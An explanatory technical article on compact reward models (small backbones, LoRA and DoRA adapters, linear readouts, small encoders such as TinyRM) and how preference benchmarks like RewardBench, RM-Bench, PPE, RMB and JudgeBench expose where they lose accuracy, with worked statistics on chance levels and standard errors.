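# Where compact reward models fail, and how preference benchmarks can show it

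## Reward models, preference benchmarks and three ways to be compact

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, meant to track how good the answer is or how much people would prefer it. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, called the backbone. They replace the layers that predict the next word with a small layer that outputs the score, then train the model on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). The labels may come from human raters, another language model, or an automatic check such as running code.

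Reward models are best known for their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without any retraining. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used them alongside human and automatic labelling to cut a pool of preference pairs from 40 million to 26 million.

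These uses differ in who has to run the reward model, and how often. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, points out that in RLHF the computation for a large reward model is done once and spread over all later use of the finished language model. In data filtering, in routing work between software agents and in search at answer time, the reward model has to run again for every item. The computation a network does per token (a word or part of one) grows roughly with its number of parameters. In best-of-16 with a language model of 8 billion parameters, a reward model of 70 billion parameters that reads all sixteen answers therefore does nearly nine times as much computation as the model that wrote them, and one of 400 million parameters does about a twentieth as much. The delay for the user is smaller than those ratios suggest, since a network can read a finished answer in parallel but has to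 write one token by token. The extra computation is still large enough to make a compact reward model attractive, provided it does not fail in the subjects that matter to its user. Published results differ on which subjects compact reward models fail in.

### What the scores mean

Training normally rests on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

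P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training looks for weights that make the observed labels probable. In practice that means minimising, on average over the preference pairs, a loss that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, write as

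loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and exp(1.5) is about 4.48, so the predicted probability that raters prefer A is 4.48 / 5.48, or 0.82. If the raters chose A, the loss is 0.20. If they chose B, it is 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude equal to the predicted probability of the rejected answer, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

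Adding 10 to both scores multiplies each exponential by exp(10). The factor cancels, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give 0.82 again. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, so the preference pairs do not fix the level of scores on one prompt relative to another. An answer that scores 3 on a request for a poem is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on an algebra problem. This does not affect best-of-N selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But filtering answers to different prompts by a fixed cut-off on the raw score compares them across prompts, and training gives no reason to trust such comparisons. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probability computed from the two scores in a pair.

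### Three ways to save

A reward model can be compact because its backbone is small, because the developer trains few of its parameters, or because it adds a small readout to a frozen backbone. These approaches require quite different amounts of computing resources.

A small backbone takes less compute to train and run. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Pan used much smaller ModernBERT backbones, with 150 and 400 million parameters. ModernBERT is an encoder, a network that processes the whole text in both directions. Most reward models start from a decoder, which processes text from left to right and can generate it.

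A developer can also keep a large backbone and train few parameters, usually with an adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the backbone stays frozen. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter for a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. DoRA, a variant that Pan used, splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies LoRA to the direction. Both methods save memory during training because the training algorithm keeps gradients and running averages only for the weights it changes, but every example must still pass through the whole network. After training, the developer can merge the adapter by adding its product to the original matrix, which leaves the network at its original size. Scoring an answer then takes as much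 computation as it would after full training. Leaving the adapter unmerged adds a little computation but allows several reward models to share one copy of the backbone in memory.

A small readout leaves the backbone unchanged. It is a simple function, often a linear layer, that maps the backbone's internal representation of the text to a score. If that representation consists of 4,096 numbers, a linear readout needs 4,096 weights and perhaps a constant. Training takes very little compute because the backbone processes each training answer only once. The developer stores the representations and runs all further experiments on them. If the backbone is the language model that just wrote the answer, the representation already exists and scoring adds almost no compute. A separate backbone has to process each answer in full, so the readout saves nothing at that stage.

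| Saving | Training cost | Cost of scoring an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small backbone | lower | lower |
| Few trained parameters, adapter merged | lower, mainly in memory | unchanged |
| Small readout on a frozen backbone | far lower | near zero if the backbone has already processed the answer, otherwise unchanged |

Developers also combine these ways to be compact. Pan's best model for reasoning had a small backbone and a DoRA adapter, so we cannot tell from its scores alone how much either choice reduced performance. To attribute a loss to one choice, we need a matched comparison, in which the compact and full-scale models differ only in the property under study and share their data, answer format and tuning effort. The full-scale model has a larger backbone in the first row of the table, and the same backbone with all its parameters trained in the other two.

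### Accuracy, chance and noise

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random scores would reach 50%. The size of the margin does not count. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48, a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong copy scored 4.66. Pairwise accuracy counts the model as right when the correct explanation is paired with the first wrong copy, despite the 0.01 margin, and as wrong when it is paired with the longer one.

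Best-of-N accuracy is stricter. An item counts as correct only if the right answer outscores every wrong one, so the Schrödinger item fails. With one right answer among N, random guessing succeeds 1/N of the time. The stricter rule can lower a model's score considerably. On the helpfulness half of the RMB benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the same 34-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.4% on pairs and 60.4% on best-of-N lists.

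Percentages from different formats are therefore hard to compare directly. A rough solution is to rescale each score so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. Liu and colleagues, in their Skywork evaluation, list an older 8-billion-parameter model at 92.5% on RewardBench, where chance is 50%, and at 73.1% on RewardBench 2, where chance is 25% for most items. The rescaled scores are 85% and about 64%. This drop of about 21 points is slightly larger than the 19-point drop in the raw scores, so the lower chance level does not explain it.

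The domain gap is the full-scale model's accuracy minus the compact model's accuracy on the same items in one domain. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested two InternLM2 reward models, with 20 billion and 7 billion parameters. If we treat the larger as the full-scale model, the gap is 5.8 percentage points in knowledge, 8.2 in reasoning, zero in coding and minus 5.4 in mathematics, where the smaller model scored higher.

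That reading falls apart once the number of items comes in. An accuracy p measured on n independent items has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

JudgeBench has 56 mathematics items. The larger model got 66% of them right, so the standard error of its accuracy is sqrt(0.66 × 0.34 / 56), or 6.3 points. The gap of minus 5.4 points amounts to three questions. Coding accuracy is measured less precisely because there are only 42 items. A model at 50% would have a standard error of 7.7 points and a 95% interval from about 35% to 65%. On the 984 code pairs in RewardBench, the same accuracy would have a standard error of 1.6 points. Since both models answer the same items, a paired test is a better way to judge the gap than comparing two separate standard errors.

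The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but several benchmarks draw many comparisons from each prompt. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons for each of its 129 chat prompts. At an accuracy of 70%, treating all 1,161 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while using the number of prompts as the sample size gives 4.0. The true standard error will usually lie between the two, and the number of prompts is the safer choice.

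### Six benchmarks

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first general benchmark for reward models. Most of its chat pairs compare a strong language model's answer with a weaker one's, and its "chat hard" pairs include answers written to look good without doing what the prompt asked. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers responses that refuse dangerous requests and responses that answer harmless requests containing alarming words. The reasoning pairs compare correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a model's wrong solutions. The reasoning score weighs mathematics and code equally, although code has more than twice as many pairs.

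*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) switched to a format with one right answer among four and drew about 70% of its prompts from unpublished human requests. The "Precise instruction following" category covers constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u. "Focus" tests whether an answer keeps to the request. "Ties" contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It is scored separately, on whether all the right answers beat the wrong ones by a margin larger than the spread in scores among the right ones.

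RM-Bench isolates the effect of style on reward models' judgments. Liu, Yao and colleagues generated most of the chosen and rejected answers with the same model, GPT-4o, and produced three versions of each: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every version of the chosen answer with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the rejected answer has the more elaborate style.

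PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), has two halves. The first uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and excludes ties when calculating accuracy. For the second, Frick, Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single model and checked them automatically. They drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer, and also plotted how often the reward model's top-scored answer is right as the number of candidates grows. Several of the 32 answers may be right, so the chance that a random choice is right equals the share of right answers, rather than 1 in 32.

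RMB covers 49 kinds of request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 graded the answers. In a sample, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's ranking on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, so some of the labels are open to dispute. JudgeBench consists of hard questions on which GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues designed it for language models that act as judges and compare two answers directly. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its chance level is 50%.

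| Benchmark | Domains and number of items | Answer format | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs: chat 358, chat hard 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 (mathematics 447, code 984) | one chosen, one rejected | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts: factuality 475, precise instruction following 160, mathematics 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 | one right, three wrong; several right in ties | 25%; ties scored separately |
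| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts: chat 129, safety 441, mathematics 529, code 228 | nine pairs per prompt | 50% |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs of mixed requests | two answers and a human vote | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts: general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, code, instruction following | 32 answers; five pairs per prompt | 50% on pairs; share of right answers on lists |
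| RMB | helpfulness: 10,067 pairs, 2,109 lists; harmlessness: 7,064 pairs, 1,677 lists | pairs; lists of one winner and at least two losers | 50% on pairs; at most 33% on lists |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs: knowledge 154, reasoning 98, mathematics 56, coding 42 | one right, one wrong | 50% |

Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, lists RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and JudgeBench among its evaluation sets. Published item counts for the benchmarks do not always agree. For the chat part of RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues give 183 prompts in their text but 129 in their table, and *RM-R1* (2025) also gives 129. Zhou and colleagues report over 18,000 pairs in RMB, but the category counts in their appendix add up to 17,131, and *RM-R1* gives 25,845 instances. *RM-R1* also swaps the safety and reasoning counts of RewardBench. Standard errors should therefore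 be computed from a count of the items in the data actually used.

Like the counts, the meaning of domain names varies between benchmarks. Chat items in RewardBench usually test whether a model can pick the better of two general answers. In RM-Bench, the model has to tell which of two chat answers contains a planted factual error, which is closer to the factuality domain in RewardBench 2. A compact model could therefore do well on one benchmark's chat items and badly on the other's without the results being contradictory.

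## Training few parameters: what adapters and frozen backbones lose

A reward model with an adapter uses its whole backbone to score answers, so it is no smaller than a fully trained model with the same backbone. If it still scores lower on a benchmark, the cause may be the restriction on how its weights can change, or a training setting, such as the learning rate, that suits one method better than the other.

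### How LoRA and DoRA change a weight matrix

Let W0 be one of the backbone's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns. Full training can change all mn of its entries. LoRA leaves W0 as it is and learns a correction BA, where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the output of the adapted layer for an input x as

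y = (W0 + (α / r) BA) x

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, so at first the adapted backbone behaves exactly like the original.

B and A together have mr + rn entries. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. Multiplying an input x by A gives only eight numbers, and multiplying those by B gives a mixture of B's eight columns, so the correction to the layer's 4,096 outputs is always a mixture of the same eight directions. If a task needs more than eight new directions in that layer, rank 8 is too low, although the adapters in other layers may make up for it.

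DoRA relaxes a different restriction. Each column of a weight matrix has a length, called its magnitude, and a direction. The column (3, 4), for example, has magnitude 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA keeps the magnitudes as a separate list of trainable numbers g and computes the adapted matrix as

W = g × (W0 + BA) / ‖W0 + BA‖

where the division gives each column a length of 1 and the multiplication then gives it its new magnitude. To double the magnitude of our column without turning it, DoRA changes one number from 5 to 10. LoRA has to find values of B and A that add exactly (3, 4) to that column, and the same few directions have to serve every other column as well. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite an observation by DoRA's inventors that LoRA has difficulty changing magnitude and direction independently. The extra freedom costs 4,096 more trainable numbers in the example above, for a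 total of 69,632. Pan used DoRA in small encoders, but the comparisons with full training below all used LoRA.

### Google's comparison of reward models

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) directly compared LoRA training with full training on reward models. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023: S (the largest), XS and XXS. They attached LoRA adapters to the attention matrices, which control how the network combines information from different words, and trained less than 0.1% of the largest model's parameters. This cut peak memory to between 43% and 74% of what full training needed.

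The reward models covered four domains. For harmlessness, crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two replies. For helpfulness, each pair consisted of two Reddit comments, one with more votes than the other. For summarisation, annotators compared two summaries of a Reddit post. For interface control, the data were recordings of people operating Android apps, and the reward model learned to judge whether an action was right. The table gives the gap for each domain in percentage points. A positive number means the adapter lost accuracy.

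| Backbone | LoRA rank | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation | Interface control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 16 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| S | 8 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| S | 4 | −2.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.9 |
| S | 1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| XS | 8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | – | −0.6 |
| XS | 4 | – | 0.2 | 1.3 | −1.1 |
| XXS | 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | −2.7 |
| XXS | 4 | – | 2.4 | 2.2 | −1.4 |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full training on the largest backbone and falls slightly short on the smallest. On the smallest backbone, LoRA scored below full training in all three text domains but above it in interface control. On the largest, LoRA did less well than this conclusion suggests. It trailed full training at every rank in helpfulness and interface control, and in harmlessness and summarisation the outcome depended on the rank. In a separate test on questions about images,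 with Gemini Pro as the backbone, LoRA scored 0.6 to 1.2 points below full training across all five ranks.

These losses are small compared with the losses from using a smaller backbone. With full training, moving from S to XXS lowered scores by 3.2 points in harmlessness, 3.0 in helpfulness, 3.3 in summarisation and 8.7 in interface control. An adapter on the larger backbone was the better choice in all four domains for developers who can run a model of that size.

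If low rank were limiting the reward models, accuracy should rise with rank. On the largest backbone, which has results at four ranks, it does so only for interface control, from 90.8% at rank 1 to 92.2% at rank 16. For harmlessness, accuracy fell from 79.1% at rank 8 to 75.0% at rank 16. Low rank is a poor explanation for this drop, since the rank 16 adapter is less restricted. Chance in training or a poor choice of settings seems more likely. On the two smaller backbones, going from rank 4 to rank 8 raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points in three of four comparisons and lowered it by 0.5 points in the other. These gains are weak evidence that rank matters, because they are small compared with the four-point drop.

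The helpfulness test split has 18,409 pairs, so each accuracy on it has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the choice of test items probably does not explain the losses. Variation between training runs might explain them, but Sidahmed and colleagues report only one figure per setting. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which is fairer than using one rate for both. For harmlessness, the best rate was 0.00001 for full training and 0.0002 for LoRA. For helpfulness, some of the best rates were at the edge of the range they searched. On the largest backbone, rank 16 did best at the lowest rate and rank 4 at the highest, so better rates may lie outside that range.

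Sidahmed and colleagues drew all their test items from the same datasets as their training items, and they leave other data to future work. They also tested no mathematics, code or factual knowledge. The nearest evidence on mathematics and code comes from language models that write answers. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on both subjects. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full training, while rank 256 matched it for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. A reward model could lose less, because recognising a faulty program may need smaller weight changes than writing a correct one.

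### A gap that came from the learning rate

Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the monitoring company Fiddler AI, also ran the most careful experiment described here, published as a preprint in October 2026. Their models classify a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. The main comparison used an encoder with about 400 million parameters. Full training updated all of them, while LoRA, applied at rank 16 to every linear layer, trained about 8 million. They ran each method 15 times on the same 29,095 training prompts, with different random seeds, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones.

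Before any run, the team decided to call the methods equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lay wholly between −2 and +2 points. Each method used a learning rate taken from earlier work, ten times higher for LoRA than for full training. Full training reached 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a difference of 2.06 points with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95. Full training was therefore ahead, but the equivalence test was inconclusive. A few bad runs did not seem to explain the gap, since ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully trained one.

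The team then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation prompts. Both did best at a quarter of their original rate. At the original rate, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best on these prompts, and full training scored 0.2 points below its best. At five times the original rate, LoRA fell to 68.0% while full training still reached 83.2%. In 15 new runs each at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full training 84.07%. The interval for the difference, from −0.75 to 0.00, was well inside the margin.

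A poor learning rate had therefore looked like a limit of the adapter. Repeating the runs could not reveal this, because all 15 LoRA runs used the same rate. The gap that disappeared was about as large as most of the losses in Google's table, so those losses may be due as much to tuning as to LoRA itself.

On a decoder of the same size, full training beat LoRA by 2.65 to 2.75 points when the models learned from the label alone. Alderete and colleagues did not tune the decoder's learning rates in the same way, and halving LoRA's rate in one of these formats gained it 1.67 points. When the decoder also learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA rose from 78.7% to 82.7% and full training from 81.3% to 82.6%. Learning to write a fixed sentence of similar length did not help. Part of LoRA's gain may reflect its poorly tuned starting point, but the result suggests that how much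 an adapter loses depends on what the model learns to produce. A standard reward model produces only a score and gets no such extra signal.

These findings come from a classifier that labels one prompt at a time. A reward model has to rank two answers that may both be acceptable, so the equivalence needs to be tested separately for reward models. The warning about learning rates is more likely to apply to them, because it concerns any comparison in which one method is more sensitive to a setting than the other.

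### Similar accuracy through different weights

LoRA and full training may change the backbone differently even when they reach the same accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after training using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output, with a strength called its singular value. They looked for strong directions in the trained matrix that resembled none in the original, and called them intruder dimensions.

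The measure of resemblance was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A new direction can have a low similarity to all 4,096 original directions because it mixes a little of each. An even mixture would have a similarity of 1/64 to each one.

The team studied RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on six classification tasks, and Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Full training adjusted existing directions and almost never produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of a matrix. LoRA added new directions. In the Llama models, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but they were gone at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics. The RoBERTa models still reached similar accuracy on their tasks with either method.

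Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured forgetting, the loss of ability on text like the pretraining data or on tasks unrelated to the new training. LoRA usually forgot less than full training, but at high learning rates it forgot more, and those runs also had more intruder dimensions. To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, this removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. LoRA also did worse than full training when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged before the next task began. A developer who updates a reward model this way, say for chat and then for code, should retest the earlier domains after each step.

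Two reward models that are equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training datasets may not rank unfamiliar answers equally well, and the forgetting results do not show which will do better. In the experiment by Alderete and colleagues, at the original learning rates, the fully trained encoder led LoRA by 2.1 points on the familiar test prompts and by 5.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 27.1% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, against 37.9% for LoRA, although error rates on this set varied greatly between runs. The finding that the two methods are equivalent after retuning covers only familiar prompts, so it leaves open whether a better learning rate would also close these wider gaps.

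### Linear readouts on a frozen backbone

A readout is more limited than an adapter because it can only weigh features that the backbone already computes.

A language model's internal representations already contain some of the information a reward model needs to judge mathematics. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers averaged the model's representations over all the words of a solution, reduced the result to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. It separated right from wrong solutions with about 80% accuracy, whichever layer the representations came from. How much better that is than guessing depends on the share of solutions that were right. If 70% were, always answering "right" would reach 70% accuracy.

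A readout on a frozen backbone can find useful information and still perform worse than a model whose backbone is trained. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) compares linear readouts on frozen Qwen3 models with a verifier, a model whose backbone is also trained to check whether a text meets a written criterion. For the 4-billion-parameter backbone, the readouts used 92,160 numbers drawn from all its layers. The verifier still did better on all four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, contracts, safety and steps in mathematical solutions. The comparison is not fully matched, since each readout learned a single criterion while the verifier learned to handle many.

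A readout's training data also affects which domains it fails in. The readouts in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) learned from altered image captions. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for models that process images and text, the readout on a 32-billion-parameter backbone scored 81.0% on pairs about hallucination, where one answer describes things that are not in the image. On general requests it scored 47.5%, slightly below chance. The readout on a 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 76.2% and 42.5%, so a much larger backbone did not fix the weakness on general requests. On another benchmark, the backbone scored 64.6% when the researchers asked it to judge the answers directly, while the readout scored 59.9%, so the backbone evidently held information that the readout did not extract.

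### Activation Reward Models

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to use that ability to judge responses without training any weights. The researchers turn up to 130 labelled examples into questions about whether a response meets a criterion. They run these through a frozen model and record the average output of each attention head, a component that gathers information from other words in the text. They then select the heads that matter for the task by trial and error. To score a new answer, they replace the selected heads' outputs with the stored averages and ask the model whether the answer meets the criterion. The score is the probability of "Yes". Scoring always requires the model to process this question, whereas a linear readout can need almost no extra computation.

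The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text.

| Method | Safety | Chat | Chat hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked to judge, no examples | 75.9% | 88.2% | 58.6% | 70.6% |
| LoRA, 130 examples | 77.5% | 92.4% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Activation Reward Model, 12 examples | 74.3% | 93.9% | 58.6% | 78.2% |
| Activation Reward Model, 130 examples | 78.0% | 94.7% | 57.1% | 78.9% |

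The Activation Reward Model matched or beat LoRA in three of the four categories, but 130 examples are very few for training an adapter. Conventional reward models learn from far larger datasets, and the older 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork evaluation reached 92.5% on RewardBench as a whole. The Activation Reward Model averaged 77.2% across the four categories. The 15-point gap shows how far 130 examples leave this model from a conventionally trained one, but it doesn't measure the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone, because the two models also differ in backbone and training data.

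The researchers report consistent gains in safety and explain them by what they call "taskness". They argue that a few examples make clear what counts as a safe response, whereas a few mathematics problems cover little of a field that runs from geometry to number theory. The text results fit this explanation poorly. With 130 examples, accuracy rose by 8.2 points in reasoning and by 2.1 in safety. With 12 examples, where a well-defined task should have the greatest advantage, reasoning accuracy was already 7.5 points higher than with no examples, while safety accuracy was lower. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, gained 16.2 points in reasoning and 2.1 in safety.

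The reasoning gains may have another explanation, because the examples seem to come from the same categories as the test items. The published percentages correspond exactly to 610 safety, 228 chat, 326 chat-hard and 1,301 reasoning pairs, which is what remains of RewardBench's categories after removing 130 pairs from each. RewardBench's mathematics pairs compare reference solutions with a language model's wrong ones, so a few examples could teach the method to tell them apart by style. On the mathematics items of Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark with images, the method gained only 2.6 points with Qwen and lost 0.2 with LLaVA.

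The large gains in safety come from Multimodal RewardBench, where Qwen rose from 79.6% to 98.2% and LLaVA from 4.9% to 81.6%. LLaVA's initial score is far below chance for pairs. If LLaVA was answering in the requested form, it was almost always choosing the wrong answer, so a few examples only had to reverse its choice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* attributes scores in this safety category to the length of the answers, which would make such a reversal easy to learn.

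The researchers also built a test of resistance to surface cues. For one part, they had GPT-4o-mini lengthen the wrong answer in each pair while keeping its errors. Qwen judged 1.4% of these pairs correctly without examples, and 78.4% after 80 examples of the same kind. It may have learned to ignore length and judge the errors, but it would also do well if it had only learned to prefer the shorter answer. Testing it on pairs in which the longer answer is correct would show which it had learned.

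## Small encoders: specialists, generalists and unfamiliar data

Small encoders reduce the compute needed both to train a reward model and to score an answer, whereas adapters and readouts usually reduce only the compute for training. Pan presented TinyRM, a family of encoder reward models, as preliminary work at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. The 400-million-parameter models matched a 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and came close on its safety pairs, but did much worse in chat. They reached the reasoning and safety results only as specialists, each trained for a single domain.

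### How an encoder learns to choose

*Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, TinyRM's backbone, which can process up to 8,192 tokens of text at once. During pretraining, ModernBERT learned to predict hidden words in a text from the words on either side.

Pan turned the choice between two answers into the same exercise. The network reads an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", then the two answers, labelled choice 0 and choice 1, and then the sentence "The better option is choice" with a blank at the end. It predicts the missing digit, and training raises the probability of the correct one. Because the network sees both answers at once, it outputs a preference between them instead of a score for each, and Pan acknowledges that this makes the comparison with official RewardBench results unequal. Best-of-N selection also takes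 more computation this way. A knockout between 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, so the network reads 30 answers instead of 16.

Pan also tried a more conventional design, with a small classification layer on top of the encoder, and a version that labelled every token as part of a good or bad answer. Both did worse, but the paper gives no figures.

Pan froze some of the lower layers in each model to preserve the encoder's general knowledge of language. Pan used DoRA to train the reasoning specialists and ordinary training for the other models.

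| Model | Training pairs | Frozen layers | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M chat | 182,500 | 26 of 28 | no |
| 400M reasoning | 54,600 | 12 of 28 | rank 128 |
| 400M safety | 42,100 | 7 of 28 | no |
| 400M, all domains | 279,200 | 5 of 28 | no |
| 150M chat | 182,500 | 2 of 22 | no |
| 150M reasoning | 54,600 | 17 of 22 | rank 128 |
| 150M safety | 42,100 | 12 of 22 | no |

All the reasoning pairs came from a version of the Skywork preference data with test-data overlap removed. The safety specialists trained on Skywork pairs and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons. About 88% of the chat pairs came from HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two replies in a conversation. The other chat pairs were Skywork pairs and comparisons of answers written with the help of web search.

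### Results by domain

The table shows the RewardBench accuracies that Pan reports. The OpenAssistant model is an older encoder, about the same size as the larger TinyRM models. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, released it in February 2023, according to the history of the project's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023).

| Model | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
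| TinyRM specialists, 400M | 91.2% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 86.4% |
| TinyRM specialists, 150M | 83.3% | 78.4% | 73.5% | 78.4% |
| TinyRM generalist, 400M | 76.7% | 79.2% | 71.0% | 75.6% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 38.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 90.6% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 84.7% | 81.6% | 93.0% | 86.4% |

If we take the 70-billion-parameter model as full-scale, the domain gaps of the 400M specialists are 10.9 points in chat, 3.5 in safety and −0.6 in reasoning. The reasoning difference is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the models are level there. The chat gap is much too large to be noise, but the comparison is not matched, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and answer format.

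The full-scale model used for comparison makes the encoders look stronger in reasoning, because much smaller decoders have outscored it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports scores of 96.7% in reasoning and 92.7% in safety for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The 400M specialists score 5.5 and 3.4 points lower, respectively. This comparison is also more informative, because the Skywork model's developers compiled the data used to train TinyRM's reasoning specialists.

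The chat scores are harder to interpret because Pan merged RewardBench's separate scores for ordinary chat and "chat hard" into a weighted average without giving the weights. The two scores can differ widely. *S2J* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 97.5% on ordinary chat and 58.3% on chat hard. Weighting these by the number of pairs would give 75.5%, while a heavier weight on ordinary chat could give more than 90%. A merged score of 78.8% could therefore come from a model that is mediocre at both, or from one that handles ordinary conversation well but fails when an answer is written to mislead.

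The 150M specialists scored 5.3 points lower than the 400M specialists in chat, 7.9 lower in reasoning and 10.9 lower in safety. The number of frozen layers and other settings also changed, so these differences are only a rough guide to the effect of encoder size. Still, they give no reason to think that chat needs a large encoder more than reasoning does.

Pan searched for the best learning rate, DoRA rank, number of frozen layers and instruction wording, but doesn't mention separate validation data for choosing among them. If the choice was based on RewardBench scores, the published scores are somewhat too high. For example, if 20 equally good configurations had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 1.9 points above their average. Correcting for a bias of that size would turn the tie in reasoning into a small loss and slightly widen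 the chat gap.

### Two explanations for weak chat

Pan suggests that large decoders do well in chat because their developers had already trained them on conversations, while ModernBERT had no such training. To test this, Pan trained ModernBERT for one pass over OpenAssistant's conversation data. Its chat accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.9%, closing nearly half the gap to the 70-billion-parameter model.

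The gain supports the explanation, but the experiment had no control to test whether extra training on other text of similar length would have helped as well. The paper also doesn't report how the tuning affected reasoning or safety.

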